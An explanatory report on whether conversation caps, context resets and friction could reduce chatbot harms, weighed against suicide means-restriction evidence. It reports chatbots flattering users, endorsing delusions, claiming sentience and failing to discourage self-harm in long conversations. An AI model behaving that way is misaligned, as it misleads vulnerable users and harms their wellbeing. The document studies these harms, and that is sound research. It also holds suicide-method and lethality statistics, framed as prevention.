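# Friction and conversation caps as harm reduction for conversational AI

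## How chatbot limits work and what they are meant to prevent

A conversation limit is a rule or design feature that stops, slows or resets an exchange between a person and a chatbot. Some limits end the conversation after a set number of messages or hours, some clear the messages the chatbot can read, and some show a reminder but let the user continue. As safety measures, they are a form of harm reduction, the public-health practice of making a risky activity less dangerous without requiring anyone to give it up. A related and well-studied approach is means restriction, or preventing suicide by making a lethal method harder to reach or less lethal. Do limits on chatbots reduce harm in the same way?

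The question of limiting chatbot use came out of cases like that of Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter near Toronto with no history of mental illness. In May 2025 Brooks asked OpenAI's ChatGPT to explain the number pi. Over the next 21 days he spent about 300 hours talking with it and came to believe he had discovered mathematics that could break the encryption protecting the internet. *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here's how it happens*, a New York Times report syndicated in DT Next in August 2025, draws on the transcript and describes him skipping meals, staying up late and writing to security agencies. He asked the chatbot for a reality check more than fifty times, and each time it reassured him. In NPR's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026), he recalls having suicidal thoughts after the belief collapsed. He sued OpenAI in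 November 2025. Nina Vasan, a Stanford psychiatrist who reviewed hundreds of pages of the chat, saw signs of mania with psychotic features and thought his cannabis use was significant, but Brooks's own therapist did not think he was psychotic. Vasan advised chatbot companies to interrupt excessively long conversations and suggest sleep.

Brooks helped found the Human Line, a support group that has documented almost 300 such cases, according to *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026). The same paper cites press reports that link serious cases to at least 14 deaths. People volunteer these accounts, so the count can't be used to estimate how common the problem is. By OpenAI's estimate, about seven in every 10,000 people who use ChatGPT in a given week (0.07%) may be showing signs of psychosis or mania. That would be about 560,000 people at 800 million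 users, but the estimate doesn't show whether the chatbot contributed.

What happened to Brooks is usually called a delusional spiral, a long exchange in which user and chatbot reinforce each other's false beliefs. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examined 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm. More than 80% of the chatbot's messages showed markers of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. In about a fifth of its messages, the chatbot presented itself as sentient. The study had no comparison group of unharmed users, so it can't show how much these spirals differ from ordinary long chats.

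### Why length can change the replies

A turn is one user message and the chatbot's reply. A session is one continuous conversation, which lasts until the user, the service or a reset ends it. The context is the text available to the model when it generates its next reply, including the conversation so far.

A language model keeps no memory of a conversation between turns, so each time the user sends a message, the software gives the model the earlier conversation again with the new message at the end, and the model writes a continuation. Anthropic's developer guide *Context windows* describes this process. At turn 200, the input therefore contains 199 earlier user messages, 199 earlier replies, the operator's standing instructions and the new message. If the chatbot flattered the user at turn 10, that flattery is part of the input for every later reply.

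A chatbot's model can process only a limited amount of text at once. For current Anthropic models the limit is up to a million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), or about three copies of *Moby-Dick*. Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* explains that in the early days of AI chat, users who reached the limit had to start over. Now the software has the model summarise the conversation, replaces the original with the summary, and lets the user continue, a process called compaction. Engineers have thus been removing a crude limit on conversation length, though nobody had designed it for safety.

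Long-conversation drift is a change for the worse in a chatbot's behaviour as a conversation lengthens. It has several possible explanations, which may all be partly right. The operator's instructions stay the same length while the conversation grows, so they may count for less; *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reviews research that proposes this mechanism. Accuracy and recall also fall as the context fills. Another possible explanation is that the chatbot continues the story the conversation has established. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who read part of Brooks's transcript, compares chatbots to improvising actors who build on whatever the scene has already established. By the time Brooks asked whether he sounded delusional, the conversation was already a story about a breakthrough. OpenAI acknowledged a version of the problem in *Helping people when they need it most*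 (2025), writing that parts of a model's safety training may degrade over a long exchange, so that a chatbot which at first points to a crisis line might many messages later give an answer its safeguards should have stopped.

The number of turns is only a rough guide to the harms that limits are meant to prevent. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had AI systems play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns with three open models, and tracked how far each model's internal activity moved from its usual assistant character. It moved a long way in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about the AI's own nature, but hardly at all in coding and writing help. Someone fixing a spreadsheet formula and someone confiding in the chatbot could therefore be in quite different situations at turn 15.

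### The kinds of limit

A cap stops the conversation after a set number of turns (a turn cap) or amount of time (a time cap). A turn cap tracks the growth of the context fairly closely but doesn't account for how late at night it is. A time cap tracks the person's day more closely if it counts use across the whole day. If it counts each session separately, a user can get around it by starting a new one, and someone who checks in thirty times a day for five minutes will never reach the cap. That gap may matter because *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), which surveyed young adults, suggests that how often people use chatbots and how their use changes over time are better signs of dependence than session length.

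A memory limit restricts what the model can read but lets the user continue the conversation. It can be a context reset, which clears the conversation so that the model starts again without it. It can also restrict persistent memory, which is information from earlier conversations that a chatbot uses in later ones. Services with persistent memory typically store notes and insert them into a new chat before the user's first message, so a reset that leaves those notes in place is only partial.

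Friction is anything that makes continuing a conversation slower or more deliberate without preventing it. A chatbot can remind users how long the session has run, that it is not a person, or that it might be time to sleep. It can also delay its next reply. Some proposals combine different measures. For companion chatbots, which can sustain a social relationship with a user over many conversations, *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) suggests pauses after a certain duration or number of exchanges, along with suggestions to take a walk or call a friend.

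### Acting on the model and acting on the person

A limit can prevent harm by changing the model's input or the person's behavior, and each of these needs separate evidence.

Clearing the context removes the earlier flattery, the running story and the length of the conversation, so the model writes its next reply from its starting condition. Brooks's case is close to a test of this. He stopped believing in his discoveries after describing them to a second chatbot, Google's Gemini, which put the chance that they were real near zero. Yet when the Times journalists gave Gemini and Anthropic's Claude excerpts from the middle of the original conversation, both went along with the fantasy much as ChatGPT had. This suggests that the context mattered more than the brand of chatbot. But it is only one case, and the journalists supplied fewer than 20 messages each time. Brooks had also presented his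 discoveries to Gemini in a new way, all at once and as someone with doubts.

Resets will probably achieve less than this suggests, because the story can come back. Toner pointed out that ChatGPT's persistent memory means a fresh chat is "actually not fresh", and compaction is designed to carry a summary of the old conversation forward. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that compaction did not reliably undo a shift in the model's manner during long coding sessions, and that the shift was often there at the earliest point they measured. Users can also bring the story back. One user whose logs Moore and colleagues read had the chatbot write a message to preserve its personality, then pasted it into one new conversation after another. Even without such a message, a user in the same frame of mind will probably write the same sort of thing. Lu and colleagues found that the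 latest user message predicted the manner of the model's reply far better than it predicted the change from the previous turn, so repeating the same message after a reset may lead to much the same reply.

A reset also cannot repair faults that were present from the first turn, so a chatbot that flatters users from the outset will still flatter them afterwards. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* presents a mathematical model in which simulated users weigh evidence perfectly. In that model, restricting a sycophantic chatbot to factual statements reduced spiralling but did not eliminate it.

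Clearing the context can also do harm, because the history that pulls a model off course can hold the best evidence that the user is in danger. A question that looks harmless alone may look very different after the user has spent an hour talking about wanting to die. OpenAI makes this argument in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), which describes giving the model short notes on earlier warning signs. In the company's internal tests across several conversations, its updates improved safe responses in suicide and self-harm cases by 39%. A service that only wants to reset the model's behaviour might not need to interrupt the user, since one short inserted exchange restored the usual manner of nearly all the models measured in Ding and colleagues' experiments. But those experiments measured things like whether a coding assistant professes a favourite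 programming language, which is quite different from whether it encourages a delusion.

*It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin, 2026), a viewpoint article from King's College London, argues that people can deteriorate even when the chatbot writes nothing overtly unsafe. They lose sleep, use it compulsively, withdraw from other people and focus narrowly on their relationship with the chatbot. Ending the session might let someone sleep, which improving the chatbot's text cannot do. It might also give them time to reconsider or to hear from a friend who disagrees. James, a member of the Human Line who came to believe that ChatGPT was alive, told NPR that the group pushed back and took time to reply, whereas ChatGPT had been "such a frictionless environment".

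But a limit helps only if the time goes to something better, and how the conversation ends may also matter. Morrin points to psychotherapy, where premature or imposed endings are associated with worse outcomes, and to crisis lines, where an unplanned disconnection can end a call before the crisis has eased. Morrin acknowledges that this doesn't prove any particular chatbot rule does harm, but it does make it hard to assume that a hard stop is the cautious choice.

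Researchers can test whether clearing the context improves a chatbot's next reply by running the same model with and without the earlier conversation. Whether an enforced break leaves a person better off depends on how long the bad state lasts and what the person does instead. Only this second claim draws on suicide prevention, where the effect of means restriction depends on the same two factors.

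### What the comparison needs

A limit can protect people in the same way as means restriction only if the dangerous state is temporary, the limit takes effect during that state, many people do not switch to something else, and the others switch to something less dangerous.

Many suicidal crises are short, so a temporary obstacle can save a life. The dangerous state in a delusional spiral is less clear. A night's sleep may end it if it is exhaustion and overexcitement at three in the morning, but if it is the belief itself, a break of an hour or a day may not be enough. Brooks held his belief for about three weeks, through whatever sleep he got. James still believed in his mission months later, when he happened to read about Brooks in the newspaper.

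Timing is harder to get right for a chatbot cap than for a physical barrier, because a barrier is always in place and a cap takes effect only at a threshold chosen in advance. On the first night, eight hours after Brooks's question about pi, ChatGPT was already telling him that he was "not even remotely crazy". A limit that took effect on the fourth day would reach a user who already believed he had a mission, while one set at twenty minutes would mostly interrupt people doing ordinary tasks such as homework.

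Switching takes two forms. Displacement is continuing the same activity in another place, on another service or at another time when the first is blocked. Substitution is turning to a different means or activity. *Means restriction for suicide prevention* (2012), a paper in *The Lancet*, holds that many people do not seek another method when one becomes unavailable, and that those who do tend to use less lethal ones. Chatbot users may be able to reach an alternative by opening another browser tab. In his first week, Brooks reached the usage limit on the free version of ChatGPT and paid $20 a month to continue.

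That quota was a sales device, so it is a poor test of a safety measure, but it shows why the danger of the alternative matters as much as the number of people who take it. Brooks returned to the same conversation when he moved to the paid tier, and got out of it only when he later moved to Gemini. The same dependence appears in the suicide literature. *Suicide in Sri Lanka 1975–2012* ties the net effect of a restriction to the lethality of both the restricted method and its replacement, and Harvard School of Public Health's *Means Reduction Saves Lives* warns that restricting a method of low lethality may not lower the overall rate.

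### How much harm a limit averts

A short formula puts the conditions together:

share of harm averted = r × (1 − s × k)

Here r is the share of harm that the limit removes on the limited service, s is the share of the removed use that moves elsewhere, and k is the danger of the substitute relative to the original. A k of 0.5 means the substitute is half as dangerous. The value of r depends on whether the dangerous state passes and whether the limit arrives in time. The other two conditions are s and k.

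As a hypothetical example, suppose a service accounts for 100 units of harm and a cap removes 40 of them (r = 0.4), but half of the removed use moves elsewhere (s = 0.5). If the substitute is equally dangerous, 20 units return and the cap reduces total harm by 20%. If the substitute is twice as dangerous, all 40 units return and the cap has no net effect. If it is three times as dangerous (k = 3), 60 units return, bringing the total to 120, so the cap increases harm by 20%.

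The cap breaks even when s × k equals 1. If half of the use moves, the substitute has to be twice as dangerous to cancel the benefit, and if only a tenth moves, it has to be ten times as dangerous. The company that imposed the cap would see the same 40% fall in harm on its own service in all of these cases, because the harm that returns occurs elsewhere.

The formula assumes that the use that moves elsewhere is typical of the use the cap removed, which may not be true. The people most absorbed in a conversation have the most reason to look for another way to continue it. If the half that moves had accounted for 80% of the removed harm, s should be 0.8, and the cap would avert 8% of the harm instead of 20%, even if the substitute were only as dangerous as the original.

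## How restricting means reduces suicide

### Changes to a whole supply

In the early 1960s British homes ran on a poisonous gas made from coal, and people used it in more than two-fifths of suicides in England and Wales. From 1958 the gas industry gradually switched to a much less toxic supply for commercial reasons, and households went on cooking and heating as before. The psychiatrist Norman Kreitman charted the effect on suicide in 1976, and researchers still call the episode the coal gas story. According to *Association Between Means Restriction of Poison and Method-Specific Suicide Rates*, a systematic review, gas suicides in England and Wales fell by 85% between 1962–63 and 1970–71, and suicides by all methods fell by a third.

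These figures come from death records before and after the change, with no comparison group, so something else could have lowered suicide in the same years. The economy is an unlikely cause, because unemployment rose somewhat. Stronger evidence for the role of the gas supply is that only gas deaths fell. If people had become less suicidal, deaths by other methods should have fallen too, but the rates in the review imply that they rose by about 5%, and another analysis it includes puts the rise at 28%. In Birmingham, the fall in gas suicides, from 87 in 1962 to 12 in 1970, was nearly as large as the fall in suicides by all methods, from 144 in 1963 to 64 in 1970.

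In Scotland, gas accounted for a similar share of suicides, and gas suicides fell by 95%, yet suicides by all methods fell by only 10% between 1962 and 1975. A rise in suicides by other methods offset about three-quarters of the drop in gas suicides. Some of that rise may have been unrelated to the change in gas, since the comparison spans 13 years. In Northern Ireland, gas suicides disappeared and the overall suicide rate fell until 1973, but by 1988 it was almost 80% above its 1964 level. Those years include the worst of the Troubles, so the later rise probably has little to do with gas.

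In September 1998 the UK limited how much paracetamol, a common painkiller, shops and pharmacies could sell in one pack. This measure is the closest in form to a conversation cap, because the product stayed on sale and the rule only reduced how much people were likely to have at hand in a crisis. The government restricted aspirin at the same time so that people would not switch to it. Deaths from paracetamol poisoning in England and Wales fell 27%, from an average of 212 a year in the six years before the rule to 154 a year in the six years after.

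In *Interrupted Time-Series Analysis of Regulations to Reduce Paracetamol (Acetaminophen) Poisoning*, Morgan and colleagues tested whether the rule caused the fall by comparing the trend in paracetamol deaths with trends in other fatal poisonings. If deaths from unrelated drugs fell in the same way, the fall can't be credited to the new packs. They found little evidence that the rule was responsible. In *Does Restricting Pack Size of Paracetamol (Acetaminophen) Reduce Suicides?*, Buckley and Gunnell (2007) sympathised with readers who found that conclusion puzzling after such a large drop.

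Keith Hawton and colleagues extended the analysis in 2013 and concluded in favour of the rule. *Still dealing with paracetamol overdoses* credits it with a 61% reduction in deaths and liver transplants between 1998 and 2009. That figure combines two outcomes that may have changed by different amounts, so it is a safer guide to the direction of the effect than to its size. *Impact of different pack sizes of paracetamol* notes that the benefits did not appear in Scotland.

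Hospital admissions give a somewhat clearer result. *Effectiveness of suicide means restriction* (Steeg, Ledden and colleagues, 2025), an overview of 20 systematic reviews, reports that admissions for self-poisoning fell by between 11% and 31% in five of six studies of the paracetamol rule. It also cites a review of 11 studies of limits on medicines, which found no sign of substitution in deaths from other poisons or in overall suicide rates. The paracetamol rule probably did some good, but the evidence for it is weaker than for the gas change.

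Sri Lanka went much further and, over two decades, banned the most toxic pesticides in stages while leaving others on sale. Pesticides accounted for 60% to 80% of suicides there, according to *Prospective policy analysis*. The country's suicide rate rose from about 17 per 100,000 people in 1977 to 47 in 1995, one of the highest in the world, then fell to 24 by 2005.

*Suicide prevention through means restriction* examines the last round of bans, which phased out three products between 2008 and 2011. It uses police records to project the earlier trend forward and compares that projection with what happened. Between 2011 and 2015, the pesticide suicide rate halved, from 8.5 to 4.2 per 100,000. The rate for all methods fell by 21%, from 18.3 to 14.3, while the rate for other methods rose by 2%. In 2015 there were an estimated 937 fewer pesticide suicides than projected (margin of error 574 to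 1,389).

The country changed in other ways over these decades, and its civil war ended in 2009. *Policymaking 'under the radar'* cites an analysis in which pesticide regulation matched the long decline better than employment, divorce, civil conflict or overall pesticide use did. Better medical care is harder to rule out because better treatment of poisoning, much like a ban, would reduce pesticide deaths without affecting suicides by other methods, while peace or jobs should reduce suicide by every method. Better treatment may well explain part of the long decline, but it is a less plausible explanation for a halving in four years.

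Results elsewhere are more mixed. *Preventing suicide by restricting access to Highly Hazardous Pesticides (HHPs)* reports that overall suicide fell after new rules in Bangladesh and Colombia, as it did in Sri Lanka. In India the overall rate did not change, and in Crete even pesticide suicides stayed level after two products were no longer available. One review covered by Steeg and colleagues found bans more effective than licensing. Another included five studies of measures that made pesticides harder to get without banning them. Only one of the five was large enough to be informative, and it found no reduction in self-poisoning.

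### Barriers at a single site

A barrier on one bridge leaves other bridges and other methods available, so it is a stricter test of whether people switch. In 2013 Pirkis, Spittal and colleagues, in *The effectiveness of structural interventions at suicide hotspots*, pooled nine studies of barriers, safety nets and closed access roads at bridges, cliffs and one terrace. Deaths at those sites fell by 86%. Deaths by jumping at other sites in the same cities rose by 44%, but deaths by jumping across all sites still fell by 28%.

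The 86% and the 44% are percentages of different numbers. In the cities with figures for both kinds of site, deaths at the restricted sites fell from about 3.4 a year to 0.5, while deaths at the other sites rose from 2.8 to 3.6. The rise at the other sites therefore offset a little over a quarter of the fall at the restricted ones.

Twelve years later, a team including Pirkis repeated the analysis with more studies and found no such rise. *Impact of interventions at frequently used suicide locations* (Too, Shin and colleagues, 2025) pooled 16 studies, most of which tested a physical restriction alone. In the studies of restriction alone, deaths at the site fell by 91%. Deaths at similar sites within about 10 km were 1% lower than before, but the margin of error runs from a 28% fall to a 38% rise, so the pooled result doesn't rule out moderate displacement. At sites of a different or unspecified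 type, deaths rose by an estimated 19%, with a margin of error that also includes no change.

Suicides by the same method fell by 23% in total, but suicides by all methods showed no detectable change. The estimate was a 3% fall, and the true figure could be anything from a 17% fall to a 14% rise. If jumping accounted for 5% of a city's suicides, as it roughly does in some of these studies, and a barrier prevented a quarter of those deaths, suicides by all methods would fall by a little over 1%, which no study of this size could detect. Opponents of barriers often cite results like this one, but it is compatible both with a barrier that saves many lives and with one that saves none, so the argument has to rest on narrower counts.

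Too and colleagues attribute the difference between their result and the earlier one mainly to Toronto. In 2003 the city completed a barrier on the Bloor Street Viaduct, then second only to the Golden Gate Bridge among North American bridges for suicides. *Effect of a Barrier at Bloor Street Viaduct on Suicide Rates* (Sinyor and Levitt, 2010) was the first evaluation, and used four years of data from after the barrier was completed. Suicides at the viaduct fell from 9.3 a year to none. But citywide suicides by jumping were 56.4 a year before the barrier and 56.6 after, according to a summary from the University of Bristol, and those from other bridges rose from 8.7 to 14.2. On that evidence, the barrier had shifted the deaths to other places.

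Sinyor, Schaffer and colleagues (2017), in *Did the suicide barrier work after all?*, compared the 11 years before the barrier with the 11 years after it. The rise in suicides at other bridges had disappeared by then. Adjusted for population, suicides from all the city's bridges had fallen from 18.8 to 10.0 a year, about the same drop as at the viaduct alone. The evidence is weaker for jumping suicides overall, which fell from 57.0 to 51.3 a year, narrowly missing statistical significance. Suicides from buildings rose slightly, but chance could explain the increase. Suicides by all methods fell by 15%, but this can't be attributed to the barrier because suicides by methods other than jumping also fell.

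Sinyor and colleagues suspect that newspaper coverage explains why the early years looked so different. Newspapers ran 207 articles about suicide at the viaduct in the years around construction, many of them about the barrier's cost. Each additional article in a year was associated with about 1% more bridge suicides the next year. However, more articles were also associated with fewer suicides from buildings, and had no significant association with total jumping suicides, so the coverage may have influenced where people died more than how many died.

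A third study, which the psychiatrist David Gratzer summarises, extended the data to 2020. Suicides from the city's bridges dropped by 49% in the quarter after the barrier went up, with no significant rebound, and suicides by other methods did not rise. The researchers estimated that the barrier saved 150 lives, although no benefit was apparent after the first four years.

*Structural intervention at one bridge decreases the overall jumping suicide rate* found an even larger effect in Melbourne. After a barrier went up on the West Gate Bridge, jumping suicides across the state of Victoria were 65% below the number expected from earlier trends. That estimate depends on the projected trend being right, since the share of suicides that involved jumping fell only from 4.6% to 3.6%. *Effectiveness of physical barriers to prevent suicide by jumping from high-risk bridges* reports that suicides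 at a bridge in Auckland increased five-fold after its barrier was removed. A general decline in suicide could make a new barrier look effective, but it couldn't explain that increase.

The Golden Gate Bridge got its safety net in January 2024, at a cost of about $400 million. Shin, Pirkis and colleagues (2025), in *Change in suicides during and after the installation of barriers*, counted 2.48 suicides a month before installation began, 1.83 during it and 0.67 in the first year after completion, a 73% fall from the first period to the last. Deaths had been declining since 2013, before work started on the net, and the researchers could not adjust for the wider trend. They also had no data on suicides at other sites or by other methods.

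In early 2026 The Spokesman-Review reported that the Golden Gate Bridge had gone seven months without a death, followed by one early in the new year. The bridge's general manager said the suicide net was working as intended. *Golden Gate Bridge Suicide Net Inspires New Federal Barrier Bill* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that two US senators introduced a bill in September to help pay for similar barriers elsewhere. The net has clearly reduced deaths at the bridge, but nobody has yet shown how much it has reduced suicides in San Francisco as a whole.

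### Why a temporary obstacle can have a lasting effect

*Controlling Access to Suicide Means* gives the usual explanation, that crises pass and that less lethal substitutes leave more survivors. In 2009 the Austrian psychiatrist Eberhard Deisenhammer and colleagues examined the first point by interviewing people who had recently attempted suicide. Many recalled only minutes between first thinking of it in that crisis and acting. These timings are shaky evidence because people were reconstructing a moment of great distress, and the study could include only survivors, who may have planned less than those who died. The interval also measures how quickly a crisis led to an attempt, whereas means restriction depends more on how long the danger would have lasted if something had got in the way.

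Richard Seiden's 1978 study offers more direct evidence because it followed people who did meet an obstacle. It traced people whom others had stopped at the Golden Gate Bridge and found that the great majority had not gone on to die by suicide. Pirkis and colleagues cite similar findings for people who survived a jump, and take this as a sign that many had been ambivalent or had acted on impulse. But the people in Seiden's study were noticed by someone who intervened and perhaps got them into care, which a fence can't do. People whom nobody noticed may also have been more determined than those who were stopped.

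People who survive one crisis may still be in danger. *A comprehensive overview of paracetamol poisoning admissions and long-term outcomes*, an Australian study, found high rates of repeat poisoning among people admitted to hospital after intentional overdoses, and those who repeated had poorer long-term survival. The paper supports smaller packs because they limit impulsive overdoses, but it considers them unlikely to prevent repeat overdoses and recommends follow-up care for that purpose.

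Before the Golden Gate Bridge had a net, *Analysis of the Cost Effectiveness of a Suicide Barrier* estimated how many lives a barrier would save under a deliberately pessimistic assumption, that everyone it stopped would attempt suicide in some other way. In the calculation, an attempt at the bridge was about twice as likely to be fatal as the alternative. After allowing for some survivors who would later die by suicide, the model predicted about 286 lives saved over 20 years, out of roughly 600 expected deaths. Because the model assumed the barrier wouldn't dissuade anyone from making an attempt, all of the benefit came from the lower lethality of the alternative.

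The Hospitalist's *Suicide barriers on the Golden Gate Bridge* challenges this reasoning by arguing that the bridge is less lethal and less accessible than people assume. If the gap in lethality is smaller, the model's savings shrink. Data on actual deaths in Samoa give some support to the general idea. Suicides rose there when a highly toxic pesticide arrived and fell when the country banned it, but *An Urgent Need to Restrict Access to Pesticides Based on Human Lethality* notes that suicide attempts did not follow the same pattern. After the ban, people seem to have attempted suicide about as often as before, but more of them survived.

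Attachment to the place, rather than lethality, seems to explain why so few people moved from one bridge to another, since a jump from a similar bridge is presumably about as dangerous. In an Australian study, more than 70% of people who died at frequently used sites lived over 5 km away, and Too and colleagues suggest that they chose a site for its reputation or personal meaning. They may not have known about the alternatives or thought of them as equivalent. The Toronto researchers even suggest that such places should count as "distinct suicide methods" in some respects.

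The strength of the obstacle matters too. In 2019 the San Diego–Coronado Bridge received a row of bird spikes to deter suicides. Austin, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Surgical health policy advocacy and suicide prevention*, compared deaths there with other jumping suicides in the county and found no reduction. They recommend a proper fence. On a South Korean bridge, a system that alerted staff to unusual behaviour led to more interventions but no statistically significant fall in deaths. When the operators added a physical barrier, deaths fell by 74% and fewer people at risk came to the bridge, according to *Change in incidents of suicidal acts after intervention on a bridge*.

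Complete blockage isn't always necessary. Shin and colleagues point out that the Golden Gate net is less restrictive than many barriers, and suggest that it may work partly by changing what people expect to happen and partly by giving staff more opportunity to reach them. Signs and crisis telephones encourage people to seek help, but Too and colleagues found only one eligible study that tested such encouragement on its own, which was too few to pool. Reminders in a chatbot are closer to those signs than to a fence, so the strong results for barriers are little evidence of whether reminders work.

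### How much substitution there is

The size of the switching effect varies widely between cases. Dividing the rise in suicides by other methods by the fall in suicides by the restricted method gives a rough measure of how much of the gain was lost. This ratio corresponds to s × k in the formula for harm averted.

| Restriction | Change in restricted deaths | Change in wider total | Share of gain offset |
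|---|---|---|---|
| Sri Lanka, pesticide bans, 2011–15 | −50% | All suicides −21% | About 5% |
| England and Wales, gas, 1962–71 | −85% | All suicides −33% | About 8% |
| Pooled barrier studies, 2013 | −86% | All jumping suicides −28% | About 27% |
| Toronto, 11 years after | −99% | All jumping suicides −10% | About 36% |
| Scotland, gas, 1962–75 | −95% | All suicides −10% | About 77% |
| Toronto, first four years | −100% | No change in jumping suicides | All of it |

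These shares assume that other deaths would have stayed level without the restrictions, which rarely happens. The Sri Lankan and British figures include every method, but the Toronto and pooled figures include only jumping, so they miss anyone who switched to a different method. The Toronto figure after 11 years is based on small changes that could be due to chance.

Reviewers have read the evidence on whether people switched to other methods differently. *An Urgent Need to Restrict Access to Pesticides Based on Human Lethality* reports no compensating rise in suicides by other methods after the British gas change. Yet the review of poisons that supplied the British gas figures found that other methods rose after the change in England and Wales. Steeg and colleagues report that the same review found that, across 13 countries that changed their gas supply, suicides by other methods rose in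 eight, by between 24% and 66%, fell in two and did not change in three. They count this as evidence of substitution when they discuss gas, but later cite the review as finding no overall rise in other methods after restrictions on pesticides, gas and medicines.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as substitution. Overall suicide can fall substantially even when suicide by other methods rises 28%, and that rise may have begun before the restriction. Some writers call such a rise substitution, while others reserve the word for cases where switching cancels the benefit.

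The reviews also differ on displacement between sites. Steeg and colleagues give weight to the 44% rise that Pirkis and colleagues found, but they finished searching for reviews in March 2025, three months before Too and colleagues published their larger analysis. *Cost-effectiveness of Installing Barriers at Bridge and Cliff Sites for Suicide Prevention* had already estimated a 1% rise at nearby sites, with a margin of error from a 15% fall to a 20% rise. A British guideline review estimated a 46% rise at other sites, but its margin of error was wide enough to include a small fall. The newer estimates suggest little displacement to similar sites, and the updated Toronto data are a good reason to trust them over the older estimate.

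The reviews overlap in the evidence they use. Steeg and colleagues found that ten reviews of barriers drew on only 22 studies and that the same few bridges appeared repeatedly. They rated 12 of the 20 reviews as critically low in quality, though often because the reviewers had not registered a plan in advance, a practice that was uncommon when the older reviews were published. Almost all the evidence on barriers is observational, and none of it comes from poorer countries.

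Restricting a method also does little to lower the overall suicide rate if few people use it. In one review of youth suicide, firearm suicides fell after new gun laws in five of six studies but overall suicides did not, perhaps because young people in those countries rarely used guns. The broader evidence on gun laws shows small effects and has serious weaknesses. Means restriction has prevented many deaths, but the large national falls in suicide came from removing methods that were very lethal and very widely used.

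### One bridge or the whole gas supply

A limit on one chatbot resembles a barrier on one bridge because comparable alternatives stay open. The company that sets the limit can track use of its own chatbot but not of others, just as Shin and colleagues could count deaths at the Golden Gate Bridge but not in the rest of San Francisco. The evidence from bridges is encouraging because relatively few people moved to another site, but that depends on people being attached to one place or not knowing of an alternative. Someone attached to a particular chatbot's personality might also stay, while someone who only wants to keep talking about an idea has little reason to. Early counts can be misleading, as in Toronto, so a company would need to follow users beyond the first weeks after setting a limit.

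A rule for all chatbots resembles the change in the gas supply. It prevents displacement to rival services that it covers, leaving only substitution, which cancelled most of the gain in Scotland. The comparison fits best if the rule makes every chatbot less harmful in long conversations, because the gas change removed the poison and let people go on cooking. A universal cap would instead limit everyone's conversations, whether or not they were dangerous.

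## Does harm grow as conversations get longer?

The case for limiting conversation length depends on long conversations being more harmful than short ones. Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which researchers give a model the same message with more or less of the earlier conversation attached, then compare the replies. Long histories make some replies worse, but the effect is smaller than the difference between a good model and a bad one, and a few models give safer replies when more of the conversation is included.

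### Replaying real conversations

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a direct test. It gave 16 models from five developers excerpts of up to 20 messages from the chat logs of 18 users who had experienced delusions and psychological harm. The earlier study of delusional spirals used the same logs.

The replay goes one user message at a time. The model receives the first message in the stretch and writes a reply, which the researchers score and discard. It then receives the first message again, followed by the original chatbot's reply and the user's second message, and replies to that. By the end, the model is reading nearly the whole stretch, with the original chatbot's replies in place of its own.

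Every model therefore gets an identical history, which makes the comparison fair but doesn't show where the tested model would have taken the conversation. If a model had challenged the user at the second message, the conversation might never have reached the tenth. Judging each reply alone also misses small failures that add up over a week.

The researchers defined 16 behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion, claiming to be sentient or discouraging self-harm, and had a second model, GPT-5.1, rate from 0 to 10 how strongly each reply showed a given behaviour. A reply counts as showing the behaviour if its rating reaches a set cut-off, and the tested model's score is the percentage of its replies that do. On messages that people had also labelled, GPT-5.1 agreed with the majority about 80% of the time. Errors of that size make the percentages less precise but don't necessarily favour short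 or long conversations. However, GPT-5.1 reads the earlier messages as well as the reply, while the human labellers saw only three messages of context, so its accuracy on a reply that follows hundreds of messages is uncertain.

The scores come from bad moments in the conversations of badly affected people. The researchers picked stretches in which the original chatbot had clearly shown the behaviour, and its rate of delusional behaviour in them was 86.2%. This category covers endorsing delusions, claiming sentience, claiming abilities the chatbot lacks, and talking of awakening or cosmic consciousness. GPT-4o wrote most of those original replies, but when the researchers ran it again on the same stretches, the rate was 50.3%. Part of that gap is expected whenever someone selects the worst cases and measures again. Another part may arise because the replay left out the instructions and stored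 memories that ChatGPT adds in normal use, in which case the test understates the problem.

### What earlier messages add

Moore and colleagues measured the effect of length by giving GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from March 2026, stretches of conversation with up to 400 earlier messages from the same conversation placed before them. In stretches where users had expressed suicidal thoughts, GPT-5.4 failed to discourage self-harm in 30.0% of its replies when it was given only the stretch, and in 41.1% when it was also given the preceding 350 messages (about 175 turns).

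That 11-point rise starts from only 40 stretches contributed by six people, and fewer remain at the greatest depth, because a stretch counts there only if the original conversation had 350 messages before it. The two percentages therefore come from different sets of stretches. Those behind the 41.1% all occurred late in long conversations, when the user may have been worse off or harder to answer regardless of the extra history. The researchers also plotted results from one constant set of stretches for delusional behaviour and for discouraging violence, but not for self-harm.

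The scoring counts every reply in a stretch, so a reply to a message about something else can count as a failure to discourage self-harm. The effect of length may also have looked too small because the researchers preferred stretches that made sense without the earlier conversation, where earlier messages should matter least.

A longer history also contains more bad replies for the model to imitate. To separate that from length itself, the researchers fitted an equation to the yes-or-no scores, which in simplified form is:

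chance of the behaviour = a + b × (extra messages ÷ 100) + c × (share of earlier replies showing it)

Here a is the starting level, and c measures imitation. The main quantity is b, the change per 100 extra messages when the share of earlier replies showing the behaviour stays the same. The table lists the estimates of b beside GPT-5.4's scores without any extra messages.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.4 with the stretch alone | Change per 100 extra messages |
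|---|---|---|
| Declaring love, friendship or a unique bond | 11.1% | About +6 points |
| Delusional behaviour | 15.6% | About +4 points |
| Discouraging self-harm or violence | 63.2% | About −4 points |
| Sycophancy | About 21% | No measurable change |
| Facilitating self-harm or violence | Under 1% | No measurable change |

GPT-5.4's null result for sycophancy is more informative than its null result for harm facilitation. The model was sycophantic often enough for a change to show up, so the lack of one suggests that its sycophancy doesn't depend much on conversation length. It almost never facilitated harm, so there was very little to measure.

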